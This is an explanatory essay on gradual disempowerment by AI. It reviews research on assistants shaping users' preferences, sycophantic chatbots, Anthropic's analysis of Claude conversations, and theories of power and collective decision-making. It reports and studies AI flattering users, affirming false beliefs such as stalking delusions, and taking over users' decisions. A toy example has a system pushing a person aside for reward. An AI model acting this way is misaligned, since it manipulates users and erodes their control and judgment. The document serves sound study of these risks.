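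The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30 per cent, and a company that earns its money from engagement might disagree. They also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they warn that real users are more complicated. The choice of baseline is a more serious problem, because a random feed changes people too, and the changes that happen without a recommender aren't always good for them. A penalty of this kind would have counted against the programme that led the women near Mahabubnagar to demand clean water, because the programme moved their wishes far from what they would otherwise have been.

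Farquhar and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to change what people want without judging which changes are good. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. During training, designers calculate the system's score as if its actions had no effect on the delicate part. The system may still change that part, but doing so doesn't raise its score.

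They illustrate this with a machine that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there late and earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary system learns to push the person into the river. If designers treat the person's position as delicate, the system calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, it will take the short path.

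The invented assistant would behave in a similar way. It would calculate as if the user's first wishes would last, scoring takeover at 2 points in every round and support at 6, so it would support her. If she came to prefer takeovers for some other reason, such as a friend's advice, it would start to take over. This avoids holding her to an old measurement of her wishes, but it also means that one accidental takeover could lead to a permanent one, since the system has no reason to restore her earlier preference.

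The approach is therefore safe only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, or unlikely to be harmed when the system has no incentive to influence it. Preferences in their simulation were not stable, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. An accurate system still showed users topics they already liked, which made them like those topics more. Farquhar and colleagues add that designers can measure the necessary quantities by experiment only over a single step, and must otherwise rely on simulations or further assumptions.

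A skill that fades from disuse is unstable in this sense. The man who used to plan his family's holidays would get out of practice even if his assistant had no incentive to change him, because the assistant would still plan the trips whenever he asked. Removing the incentive also wouldn't help the clinic's patients, who stopped caring about choosing their doctor because the clinic had taken that choice away. Both proposals apply mainly to systems that gain from changing people, so the man and the patients need different solutions. He could plan every other trip himself, and the clinic could let patients choose again.

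### Rules for how wants may change

By 2026, some researchers had given up the aim of leaving preferences alone. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that any system people use for long will shape what they want, so designers should set limits on how it does this. They suggest five:

- The system should not set a person's short-term wants against her longer-term goals and values.
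- She should be able to look back on what happened and approve of it.
- Her preferences should not move too far from a chosen baseline.
- The system should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Kanwal and Tran call their workshop paper a sketch. They did not test the limits or settle how to measure them.

The invented example of the contented user shows how much these safeguards could miss. After the takeover, her wants no longer conflict. Kanwal and Tran judge approval by the preferences she has at the end, and she approves because her later self scores what happened at 50 points and the alternative at 15. She may also have no false beliefs. The duty to keep her options open is strongest when the system is unsure about her preferences, so it weakens as she settles down and becomes easier to predict. It would give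 the least protection to a person whose preferences had adapted completely.

That leaves the limit on how far her preferences may move, which would prevent the takeover if designers set it low enough and chose a suitable baseline. Kanwal and Tran recognize that the right baseline varies. For a teaching program, they suggest comparing its influence with a human tutor's. They also acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, and that helping that person might then mean changing those preferences.

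Another approach is to stop treating preferences as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) proposes that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. We already expect people in certain jobs to follow such norms. A good financial adviser explains the choices and leaves the decision to her client, even if the client would be happier not to think about it. An assistant under the same norm would support the invented user in all five rounds, because takeover would be outside its job no matter how highly she scored it.

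This seems the most promising answer to the example, since no change in her wishes could make the takeover permissible. It also matches how we treat the councillor, whose duties to residents don't shrink when she loses interest in them. But people have to negotiate the norms, and Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that if those people hold bad values, the procedure may endorse those values. People who have grown used to takeovers might likewise agree that making decisions is part of an assistant's job.

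Kazeev and Phan would instead set a minimum standard that no negotiation could lower. An AI system should be competent at what the user is trying to do, and should help only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. They want honesty to be a strict limit because a system that aims at good results could otherwise learn to deceive people for their own good. Their standard would rule out flattery, but not an assistant that honestly and competently made every decision for a user who had come to want that. To cover such a user, the standard would also have to protect her ability to decide, and designers would have to defend that protection against users who say they don't need it.

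### Would she approve on reflection?

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance for its own sake. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while someone who wants to improve her own skills needs a different kind of help. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it and help her find other sources too. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which is close to Colburn's test for covert influence.

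In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise tells its models not to flatter users or steer them towards the model's own agenda. It also asks the models to support users' ties with other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. This guidance is more like a norm for a role, since an outsider reading a conversation could often judge whether the model had followed it.

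These documents state what the companies intend, but a model's behavior also depends on what its training rewards. A written rule against seeking engagement will have less effect if training rewards user approval and users approve of responses that seek engagement.

Under Anthropic's condition about reflection, a user's enjoyment isn't enough to make reliance acceptable. The condition would rule out the case of a man who spends every evening with a chatbot and wishes he didn't. But for the invented user, the answer depends on when she reflects. Even if she were careful and sincere both times, she would score five takeovers at 10 points and refuse before the first round, then score them at 50 and agree afterwards.

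As described earlier, whatever shaped a preference may also shape the person's reflection on it. Here, unusually, the system can take part in that reflection. Suppose she asks the assistant whether she relies on it too much. It may list the points for and against, recall how her earlier decisions went, and suggest a conclusion. If its training rewarded winning users' approval, it is likely to reassure her. Even an honest assistant would judge what she would endorse largely from conversations that took place after she had changed.

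Training the assistant to discourage reliance wouldn't solve this, because it might then talk the anxious perfectionist out of automatic payments that improve her life. In both cases, she would be reflecting with help from the assistant whose influence she is trying to judge.

One solution is to ask her beforehand. Before it first takes over a decision, the assistant could explain that people who hand over such decisions often stop wanting them back, and let her set limits while she still cares. But advance instructions can bind her against her later wishes. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. The assistant must then either overrule what she wants now or make her earlier request useless.

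As a compromise, the invented user could decide at the start when to reconsider the arrangement, but leave the answer until then. She could agree that after every four takeovers she will make one decision without the assistant, and only then say whether she wants to continue. She could also talk it over with a friend who knew her before, and read what she wrote at the start about why she liked deciding for herself. If she found that she had missed making decisions, her contentment would have depended on not trying to make any. If she still preferred to hand them over, her answer would deserve more trust than one she had worked out with the assistant. But she might also prefer this because she was so out of practice that deciding had become unpleasant.

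## What evidence is there that AI use hides a loss of control from the user?

Researchers have studied whether people are handing control to AI without noticing. They have analysed conversations with chatbots and run experiments in which some people talk to a flattering chatbot and others to a less flattering one.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

In the largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI models to examine about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

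The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her without her noticing into thinking that economic needs should come before nature, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

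A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these results. They compare this potential to that of a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about his illness, so she could lead him astray, though she may not.

A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the potential to distort value judgments is mild if a user asks once whether it was rude to stop answering someone after three dates, and the AI simply tells him that it was. The potential is severe if a user brings the AI moral questions about his divorce, his children and his career, and says he trusts its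 judgment more than his own.

| What the models found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% each |
| Signs that beliefs really had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that actions really had become distorted | 0.018% |
| Signs that value judgments really had become distorted | None found |
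| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in talk about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in talk about society and culture, or about health | About 5% each |
| The same, in talk about software | Under 1% |

The 8 per cent includes moderate cases and covers only the subject where they were most common, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.076 per cent. Software, where they were rare, made up about 40 per cent of all use. Small percentages can still mean many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

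In some severe cases, Claude told users that ordinary events proved that relatives or government agents were stalking them. In others, it wrote whole courtships message by message and told users how many hours to wait before sending the next one. It seldom made up facts. More often, it agreed with what users already suspected, usually at their request.

The researchers checked the larger model's ratings against those of one person, who rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The two ratings matched 74 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 per cent of the time. Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If the model rates a mild case as moderate, it is still within one level, but it wrongly adds a conversation to the 8 per cent.

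The check is even weaker for the severe cases. The rate of 0.076 per cent amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the larger model wrongly rated just one in every 200 of the conversations it examined as severe, nearly half of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a test on 50 conversations is too small to detect an error that rare. In a separate test, the small model made the opposite error, removing about 12 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are not precise estimates, and the figures are best read as showing that severe cases are rare and concentrated in personal matters.

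### Who the ratings miss

A conversation counted as real rather than potential harm only if it contained some sign that harm had occurred. For actions, the typical sign was regret, as when a user said of a message Claude had written for him that "it wasn't me".

Suppose two women each end a friendship with a message the assistant wrote. One returns to the conversation and says she should have trusted her own judgment, so the study counts her. The other never mentions it again. She may have been right to end the friendship, she may regret it and tell nobody, or she may have decided that she never liked her friend much, as the fox decided that the grapes were sour. The study counts her in none of these cases, so it is less likely to detect people the more completely they have adapted.

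Sharma and colleagues recognize this and think their figures for real harm are probably too low. They add that finding no distorted value judgments doesn't show that there were none, because people can lose themselves in a relationship for years before they realize it. The finding is also weak evidence because, when the researchers were preparing the model to detect such cases, they could not find a clear example to test it on.

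Even the ratings of potential have a gap of this kind. The model rated each conversation separately and was instructed not to count an AI that merely agrees with a user's own values. That is sensible, since agreeing with someone doesn't impose a view on her. But suppose the councillor's assistant persuaded her in the spring that the best budget is one that passes on time, and in December she tells it so and it agrees. The December conversation would look harmless because her view had already changed.

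The definition of disempowerment also limits what the ratings can show. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his values. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values. Somebody who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. The councillor is not disempowered either, as long as she understands the arrangement and the assistant's budgets fit her values, even if she could no longer write one herself. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural loss, which could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. So we would learn little from even perfect ratings about how much influence people still have.

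### Do people want to hand over control?

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For every kind of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values received a smaller share than average, probably because many of these users had already expressed regret.

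We would expect these ratings if people were losing control without noticing, but also if they wanted to hand it over. Sharma and colleagues say the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". For example, a man who has spent an hour trying to word an apology to his brother may be delighted when Claude writes it for him, and he might be just as pleased a year later, knowing exactly how it was written.

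We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. It would help to ask them again after some months, and to ask people who had meanwhile tried making such decisions alone. The subject of the conversation doesn't alone explain the difference in ratings, since the researchers found the same pattern in every subject.

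If people approve of such replies, training based on approval could encourage them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts designed to elicit replies that take over. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies people would prefer, to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the full set. So this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, neither discouraged takeovers nor rewarded them much.

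The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply from about June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have been leaving ratings. For example, if the model made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people would have given a thumbs-down to bad code, and personal conversations would have made up more of the rated conversations.

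All of this evidence comes from one company's users and models. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, which has an interest in low figures. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, so they may have expected high figures. The team published its rating instructions, so other companies could use them on their own conversations, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's ratings because the conversations are private.

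### Changed opinions

Experiments can show that a chatbot caused a change, because the researchers decide who talks to which one. The clearest results concern people's opinions.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how much chatbots flatter. They took 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every case. On average, the 11 AI models tested cleared the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

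The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to either a flattering version, instructed to treat the person's behaviour as justified, or one instructed to treat it as unjustified. After eight exchanges, people with the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in an experiment with 804 people who only imagined being in somebody else's quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in a *Science* article that reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all.

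Flattery may not explain the whole effect, because the other chatbot was not neutral. If it persuaded people that they had behaved badly, that alone would widen the gap between the groups. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. In one of its experiments, 1,099 people talked to a chatbot about a conflict. Those who used the flattering version did not blame the other person more, and they were no worse at seeing that person's side. Cheng and colleagues asked slightly different questions, but the result suggests that criticism from the other chatbot may have caused part of the gap in their study.

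Cheng and colleagues found that participants called the flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one. A participant could know that the chatbot had agreed with her and think it did so because she was right. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* therefore goes too far in concluding that participants could not tell which kind they had been talking to. In the same article, Dan Jurafsky, senior author of the Cheng study, says that users know chatbots flatter people but don't realize that the flattery is making them more self-centred and more dogmatic about morals.

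If so, the influence is covert in Colburn's sense. The woman believes she was right partly because she thinks an impartial judge agreed with her, and she would lose that reason if she learned that the judge had instructions to agree.

An assistant can mislead even a careful reasoner by giving him examples that fit what he already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how, using a well-known puzzle in which people have to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Suppose a man guesses that each number must be two more than the last, when in fact any rising numbers will do. He asks an assistant for more examples, and it gives him ones that fit his guess, such as 10, 12, 14. If he takes them for random examples of the true rule, they look like strong evidence. Suppose only one in ten random rising sequences goes up in twos, and he began by thinking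 the two rules equally likely. One such example then makes his guess seem ten times as likely as the true rule, and a second makes it seem a hundred times as likely. He is now 99 per cent sure of the wrong rule, although every example he saw also fits the right one.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people tried a version of this puzzle. An ordinary chatbot hindered people and inflated their confidence about as much as one instructed to flatter. Examples chosen without regard to people's guesses did not have this effect.

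The same may happen with political opinions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. They warn that people like flattering chatbots and don't notice the flattery, which may make their views more extreme and overconfident. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

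A writing assistant can change its users' opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions argued either that it is or that it isn't. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts, according to 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave as their own in a survey afterwards.

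*Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that such shifts often happen without the writers noticing, and offers an explanation. A writer normally searches her memory for what she thinks, but when an assistant offers suggestions, she spends her time judging and developing those instead. She may reject many and feel fully in charge, but she has had less reason to ask herself what she would have said without them. The councillor was in a similar position when she argued only about the proposals near the top of the assistant's list.

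A writer who uses AI can also lose control of how her opinion comes across, even if the opinion itself stays the same. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI help, and readers rated the paragraphs and their writers. The AI help distorted what readers thought of the writers and their views. A writer who never hears from her readers would have no way of knowing about the distortion.

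People don't accept everything an AI suggests, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when the justifications were bad. So people do use their own judgment, at least when they can see the faulty argument. A one-sided choice of examples or suggestions is harder to spot.

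### Changed preferences

Flattery also makes people want more of it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with real conflicts, people rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. But they said this right after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether they came back.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer study, in which they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were asked to talk to it about personal matters twelve times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where a chatbot's agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

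| Outcome | Flattering compared with neutral chatbot |
|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| How much more understood people felt by others than by the chatbot | 0.13 points against 0.56 |
| How well understood people felt by others | No clear difference |
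| Time spent with other people | No clear difference |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No clear difference |

The effects are small, and of the four main outcomes the researchers had named in advance, only the first in the table changed clearly. The fall in satisfaction was an exploratory result, so it needs repeating. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) add in *Optimising for Flourishing* that the results mostly compare two chatbots with each other, although the study included a group without one. The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of flattery than about those of using a chatbot at all.

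In another experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose the one they most wanted to keep using. About 55 per cent chose the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective, so some people evidently want help with thinking more than agreement.

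A taste for an agreeable chatbot isn't an adaptive preference, because these people haven't lost their friends, but it could become one. If a woman confides in a chatbot instead of her friends, they may stop calling, and she may come to prefer the chatbot because little else is left. The three-week study found no sign of this; people with the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as before. But in another experiment, with 592 people, those who had just talked to the flattering version felt less need to discuss the matter further and expected that making a friend or partner understand them would take more effort.

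### Lost and gained abilities

None of these experiments took the AI away and tested what people could still do. The closest evidence comes from the Claude conversations. Some users told Claude that they couldn't think for themselves, and one group consulted it before almost every action, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first.

A single conversation can't show whether Claude weakened a heavily dependent user's ability to decide, because it doesn't show what she was able to do a year earlier. Many of these users were in a crisis, and a person who has just lost her partner or her home may be unable to decide anything for a while, whether she uses AI or not. About a quarter of the heavily dependent users seemed to have no working support from family, friends or professionals. A chatbot that gets someone in that state to eat breakfast may give her back a little control.

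To show that using AI had made people lose an ability, researchers would have to test them without AI before and after a period of use, and compare them with people who had not used it. For example, the man whose assistant plans the family holidays would have to plan one himself. Few chatbot trials have even the comparison group. Ruan and colleagues mention one that compared voice with text but had no group that went without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did have one, assigning some people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, for three weeks and others to play games instead. The study was about people's relationships, but the same design would work for skills.

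These studies offer just as little direct evidence that people gain control, partly because most of them set out to find harm. Sharma and colleagues expect that AI will often greatly empower people, but they did not count the conversations in which it did. If a tenant who struggles with formal letters asks Claude to write to his landlord about the broken heating, and the landlord repairs it, the tenant has gained influence over his home even though he handed over the wording. The study has no category for that gain, so we can't compare it with the harms.

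If he learned from the first letter how to write the second himself, he has also gained a skill, and he has more control than before even when Claude is unavailable. If he has to ask Claude again, his new influence lasts only as long as his access to it.

### Satisfaction that outlasts a loss

The central possibility, that people lose control and stay satisfied, has the least direct evidence. None of these studies measured both people's control and their satisfaction over time, which a study would need to do to show it. The thumbs-up ratings come closest, but they show approval of a conversation, and the people who gave them may not have lost any control.

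The one clear change in satisfaction was a slight drop in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study. People with the flattering chatbot enjoyed others' company slightly less, though they saw them as often as before and felt about as well understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues think that easy understanding from a chatbot may raise the standard by which people judge their friends. In the simple model of slow loss, a falling aspiration level hid a real loss, but here a rising one seems to have made people less content with friendships that had not measurably changed.

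Other trials found little change in how people felt. *Tailored to you* cites a 2025 trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it. Sharma and colleagues report that neither this trial nor another one of sustained AI use found lasting benefits to well-being.

Well-being would also stay unchanged if people were losing control and adapting to it, so such null results are not necessarily reassuring, nor do they necessarily mean that the advice was useless.

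## Could a whole society lose power without noticing?

When one councillor hands the budget to an assistant and stops minding, her colleagues and the residents can still object. For gradual disempowerment to go unnoticed across a whole society, most people would have to change much as the councillor did. The argument that they might has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Power passes to AI in small steps, and people welcome most of them.
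2. People's standards adapt to each step.
3. Votes, purchases and complaints carry only the wishes people have.
4. AI systems help form those wishes.
5. So the signals that would prompt a correction weaken as the loss grows.

The premises need separate tests, because the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Small steps that people welcome

Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organization RAND, says in its interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that losing control to AI might feel like convenience or relief. He thinks each decision to delegate something may make perfect sense, while millions of them together leave no human really deciding anything.

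Suppose a hospital lets an AI system schedule its operations, an insurer lets another approve the payments, and a regulator lets a third check the insurer. Each system saves time and makes fewer mistakes than the staff did. Then a patient asks why her operation keeps being postponed. The hospital refers her to the insurer, and the insurer refers her to the regulator. The regulator's staff can see only that their system found no breach of the rules, and nobody made a decision that she could ask them to change.

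Other steps are harder to welcome, such as losing a job to an AI system. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. People would have good reason to welcome the early steps but not the later ones, so the premise fits the beginning better than the end. Their ability to respond would then depend on how much influence they still had when wages fell. Strikes, for example, work because employers need the strikers, and unions would lose that leverage if AI could do the same work.

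People may also take steps they dislike, such as giving up human oversight because a firm that insists on it may lose business to rivals that don't. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, but they mostly discuss why stopping it would be hard, since economic power can be used to gain political and cultural influence. So a society could see that it was losing power and still lose it. In that case the first premise would be false, but the outcome would be just as bad.

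### Standards that fall when nobody adapts

The evidence on whether individuals adapt is mixed. Students in Laurin's experiments warmed to a restriction they thought was certain, while Germans who became poor stayed dissatisfied for years. But a society's standards can fall even if no individual's do, because older people die and are replaced by younger people who expect less.

Researchers call this a shifting baseline. The term comes from fisheries science, where each generation of scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so underestimated the decline.

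The simple model of slow and sudden loss assumed that people adapt. Suppose instead that nobody adapts and everyone always compares her power with what she had when she became an adult. Adult life lasts fifty years, there are equal numbers of adults of every age, and everyone's power falls from 100 by one point a year.

| Years since the loss began | Points of power lost | Average felt loss |
|---|---|---|
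| 25 | 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 25 |

The average sense of loss stops rising after fifty years, even though the society still has half of its power left to lose, because the people who remember the most are always dying and new adults start with no sense of loss.

The speed of the loss makes a big difference. If a society lost the same 100 points in ten years, the average felt loss at the end would be 90, because four adults in five would remember having full power. AI has developed quickly, and if a loss of power to it took only a decade or two, many people would remember having that power. But organizations replace their members faster than societies do. If a council with staggered four-year terms lost all its power over the same ten years, its average member would feel a loss of only about 20 points at the end.

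Someone who never held a power may still want it. Most women who campaigned for the vote had never voted, but they could see that men did. A new councillor who reads that her predecessors used to write the budget might ask why she can't.

People may be least likely to miss a power they never knew they had. One example is the influence they have because economies and states depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is hard to recognize because nobody has experienced its absence. People know they can vote, but probably few think of their jobs as keeping governments attentive. They could lose this influence within a few years and not miss it, even if their preferences hadn't adapted to the loss.

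### What votes, purchases and complaints leave out

The third premise is right that a resident who no longer wants a say in the budget won't vote for a candidate who promises her one, or complain that she has none. But governments and firms also respond to information that has little to do with what people want, such as statisticians' counts of deaths and auditors' reports of missing money.

They also respond to what people can do. A factory whose workers are contented but malnourished will produce less, which gives the owner a reason to feed them even if they never ask. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour, and that share has been stable for over a century. While that continues, neglecting people is expensive. If AI did most of the work, neglecting them would cost much less, and people would have to rely more on votes and complaints.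 So the premise is too strong today, but it would become truer as AI replaced workers.

AI may also affect the complaints people do make. The Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group, reports that AI tools now sort the public's comments on proposed government rules. Such a tool could help officials take account of ten thousand comments they would not have time to read. But it could also file a comment about an unforeseen problem under the nearest familiar heading, so that no official learns of the problem.

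Others hope that AI will represent people's wishes better than elections do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a hypothetical legislature in which each citizen has a personal AI, trained on her beliefs and preferences, that debates and votes for her. She could then influence hundreds of laws a year instead of choosing a party every few years. This might give much more power to people whose wishes now go unheard. But the proxy would learn from her current wishes, so if she had stopped caring about a power she once held, it would vote to give that power up.

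### Can power prevent a grievance?

Experiments have shown that a writing assistant can shift its users' opinions, which gives the fourth premise some direct support. Long before these experiments, political scientists were debating whether power can work by shaping what people want.

In the 1950s, Robert Dahl studied who got their way in New Haven on urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming to a decision. In *Power* (2005; first edition 1974), the social theorist Steven Lukes added a third dimension of power. Power can prevent people from having a grievance at all by shaping their perceptions and preferences so that they accept their place. For example, they may be unable to imagine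 an alternative or may think their position is natural. If this works, a researcher who looks for conflict will find none.

Critics asked how anyone could study a conflict that doesn't happen. Nelson Polsby pointed out that infinitely many things fail to happen in a city. He thought it wrong for outsiders to decide which of those things the residents should have wanted. Raymond Wolfinger added that if people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone has used power over them or the theory is mistaken, and the researcher can't tell which.

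The objection is serious because Lukes defines power over a person as affecting her in a way that goes against her interests. If she has no complaint, he has to say that her real interests differ from her wishes, and he seems to claim to know those interests better than she does.

He replies that she has to identify her real interests herself, under conditions where she can choose fairly independently and, in particular, free from the power in question, for example through democratic participation. A claim about her real interests is then a prediction about what she would choose under those conditions, and evidence can count against it. To show that power produced her consent, a researcher has to give a reason to think she would otherwise have wanted something else, and explain how the power kept her from wanting it.

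Lukes thinks Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution provides both. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Gary depended on one company, US Steel, while East Chicago had several steel companies. US Steel rarely intervened. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that the pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way, which left him no one to fight. Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

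The comparison is suggestive, but Gary also had a strong party organization and East Chicago did not, so the company may not explain the whole delay. It is also unclear whether people in Gary stopped wanting clean air or just thought it pointless to ask. Lukes places the study on the border between his second and third dimensions. He also admits that the case is unusually easy, because hardly anyone wants to breathe poison if the air can be cleaned without losing jobs. It is much more debatable whether people have a real interest in writing their own budgets.

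Saying that people are mistaken about their interests is less presumptuous if they are wrong only about means. Leiter's *How Are Ideologies False?* distinguishes mistakes about what is good for us in itself from mistakes about how to achieve it. A resident of Gary who valued her health but thought smoke was harmless would have been wrong about means, and a doctor could have corrected her without telling her what to value. Someone who gives control to AI because she wrongly believes she can easily take it back makes a similar mistake.

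For harder cases, Lukes suggests watching what people do when power over them relaxes, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when they see a chance to escape a low position. This test would be difficult if AI were involved in nearly everything people read and discussed, because they could rarely form a view outside its influence. A town could still ask some residents to discuss the budget for several weekends without AI and compare their proposals with the AI's.

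### Power that nobody intends to use

The companies that make AI systems may not want to lower anyone's expectations, but by Lukes's account they could still exercise power by doing so, since he allows that institutions can exercise power without anyone consciously deciding to. In *Three‐Dimensional Power*, Dowding (2006) similarly distinguishes those who dominate others knowingly from those who do so without realizing it, and thinks the two differ morally.

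But if nobody intends the result, something else has to explain it. Elster raised this problem against Lukes. He doubted that rulers could deliberately make their subjects resigned, and he thought that the benefit to rulers couldn't explain the resignation unless some feedback connected the benefit to its cause. Lukes answered that manipulation can succeed and that such feedback may exist. Critics of Marxist theories of ideology worry about the same gap. *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness* finds serious problems with the usual explanation that a ruling group's ideas come to dominate because the group controls the institutions that spread them.

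AI training could supply the feedback Elster asked for. If developers train a system on users' approval, and users approve of replies that leave them content with having less say, the training will make such replies more common, even if the developers don't intend it. The strength of this effect is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models and found that it favored replies that took over from the user about as often as expected by chance.

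Several systems together may also influence people in a way that testing any one of them would not reveal. Suppose three rival assistants all lead people to judge budgets by whether they pass on time. If a regulator removes one, its users switch to the others and keep the same view, so removing it seems to make no difference. Lukes discusses cases like this, in which two parties each do enough to change what a person does. He says both exercise power, even though removing either one alone would not change the result.

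### Counting who can decide

If people's wishes are an unreliable sign of lost power, researchers can look instead at who can determine an outcome. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a question if they agree. On a council of five that decides by majority, any three councillors form one.

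They describe three ways AI can reduce human influence. People may drop out of decisions (disenfranchisement), AI systems may join the groups that decide (enfranchisement), or AI may choose which options people see (agenda control). The table applies these to the invented council.

| Arrangement | Votes needed | Smallest groups that can decide | Those with humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five councillors | 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 |
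| Two councillors leave and nobody replaces them | 2 of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two AI systems join the five | 4 of 7 | 35 | 5 |
| AI chooses two options for the five to vote on | 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 |

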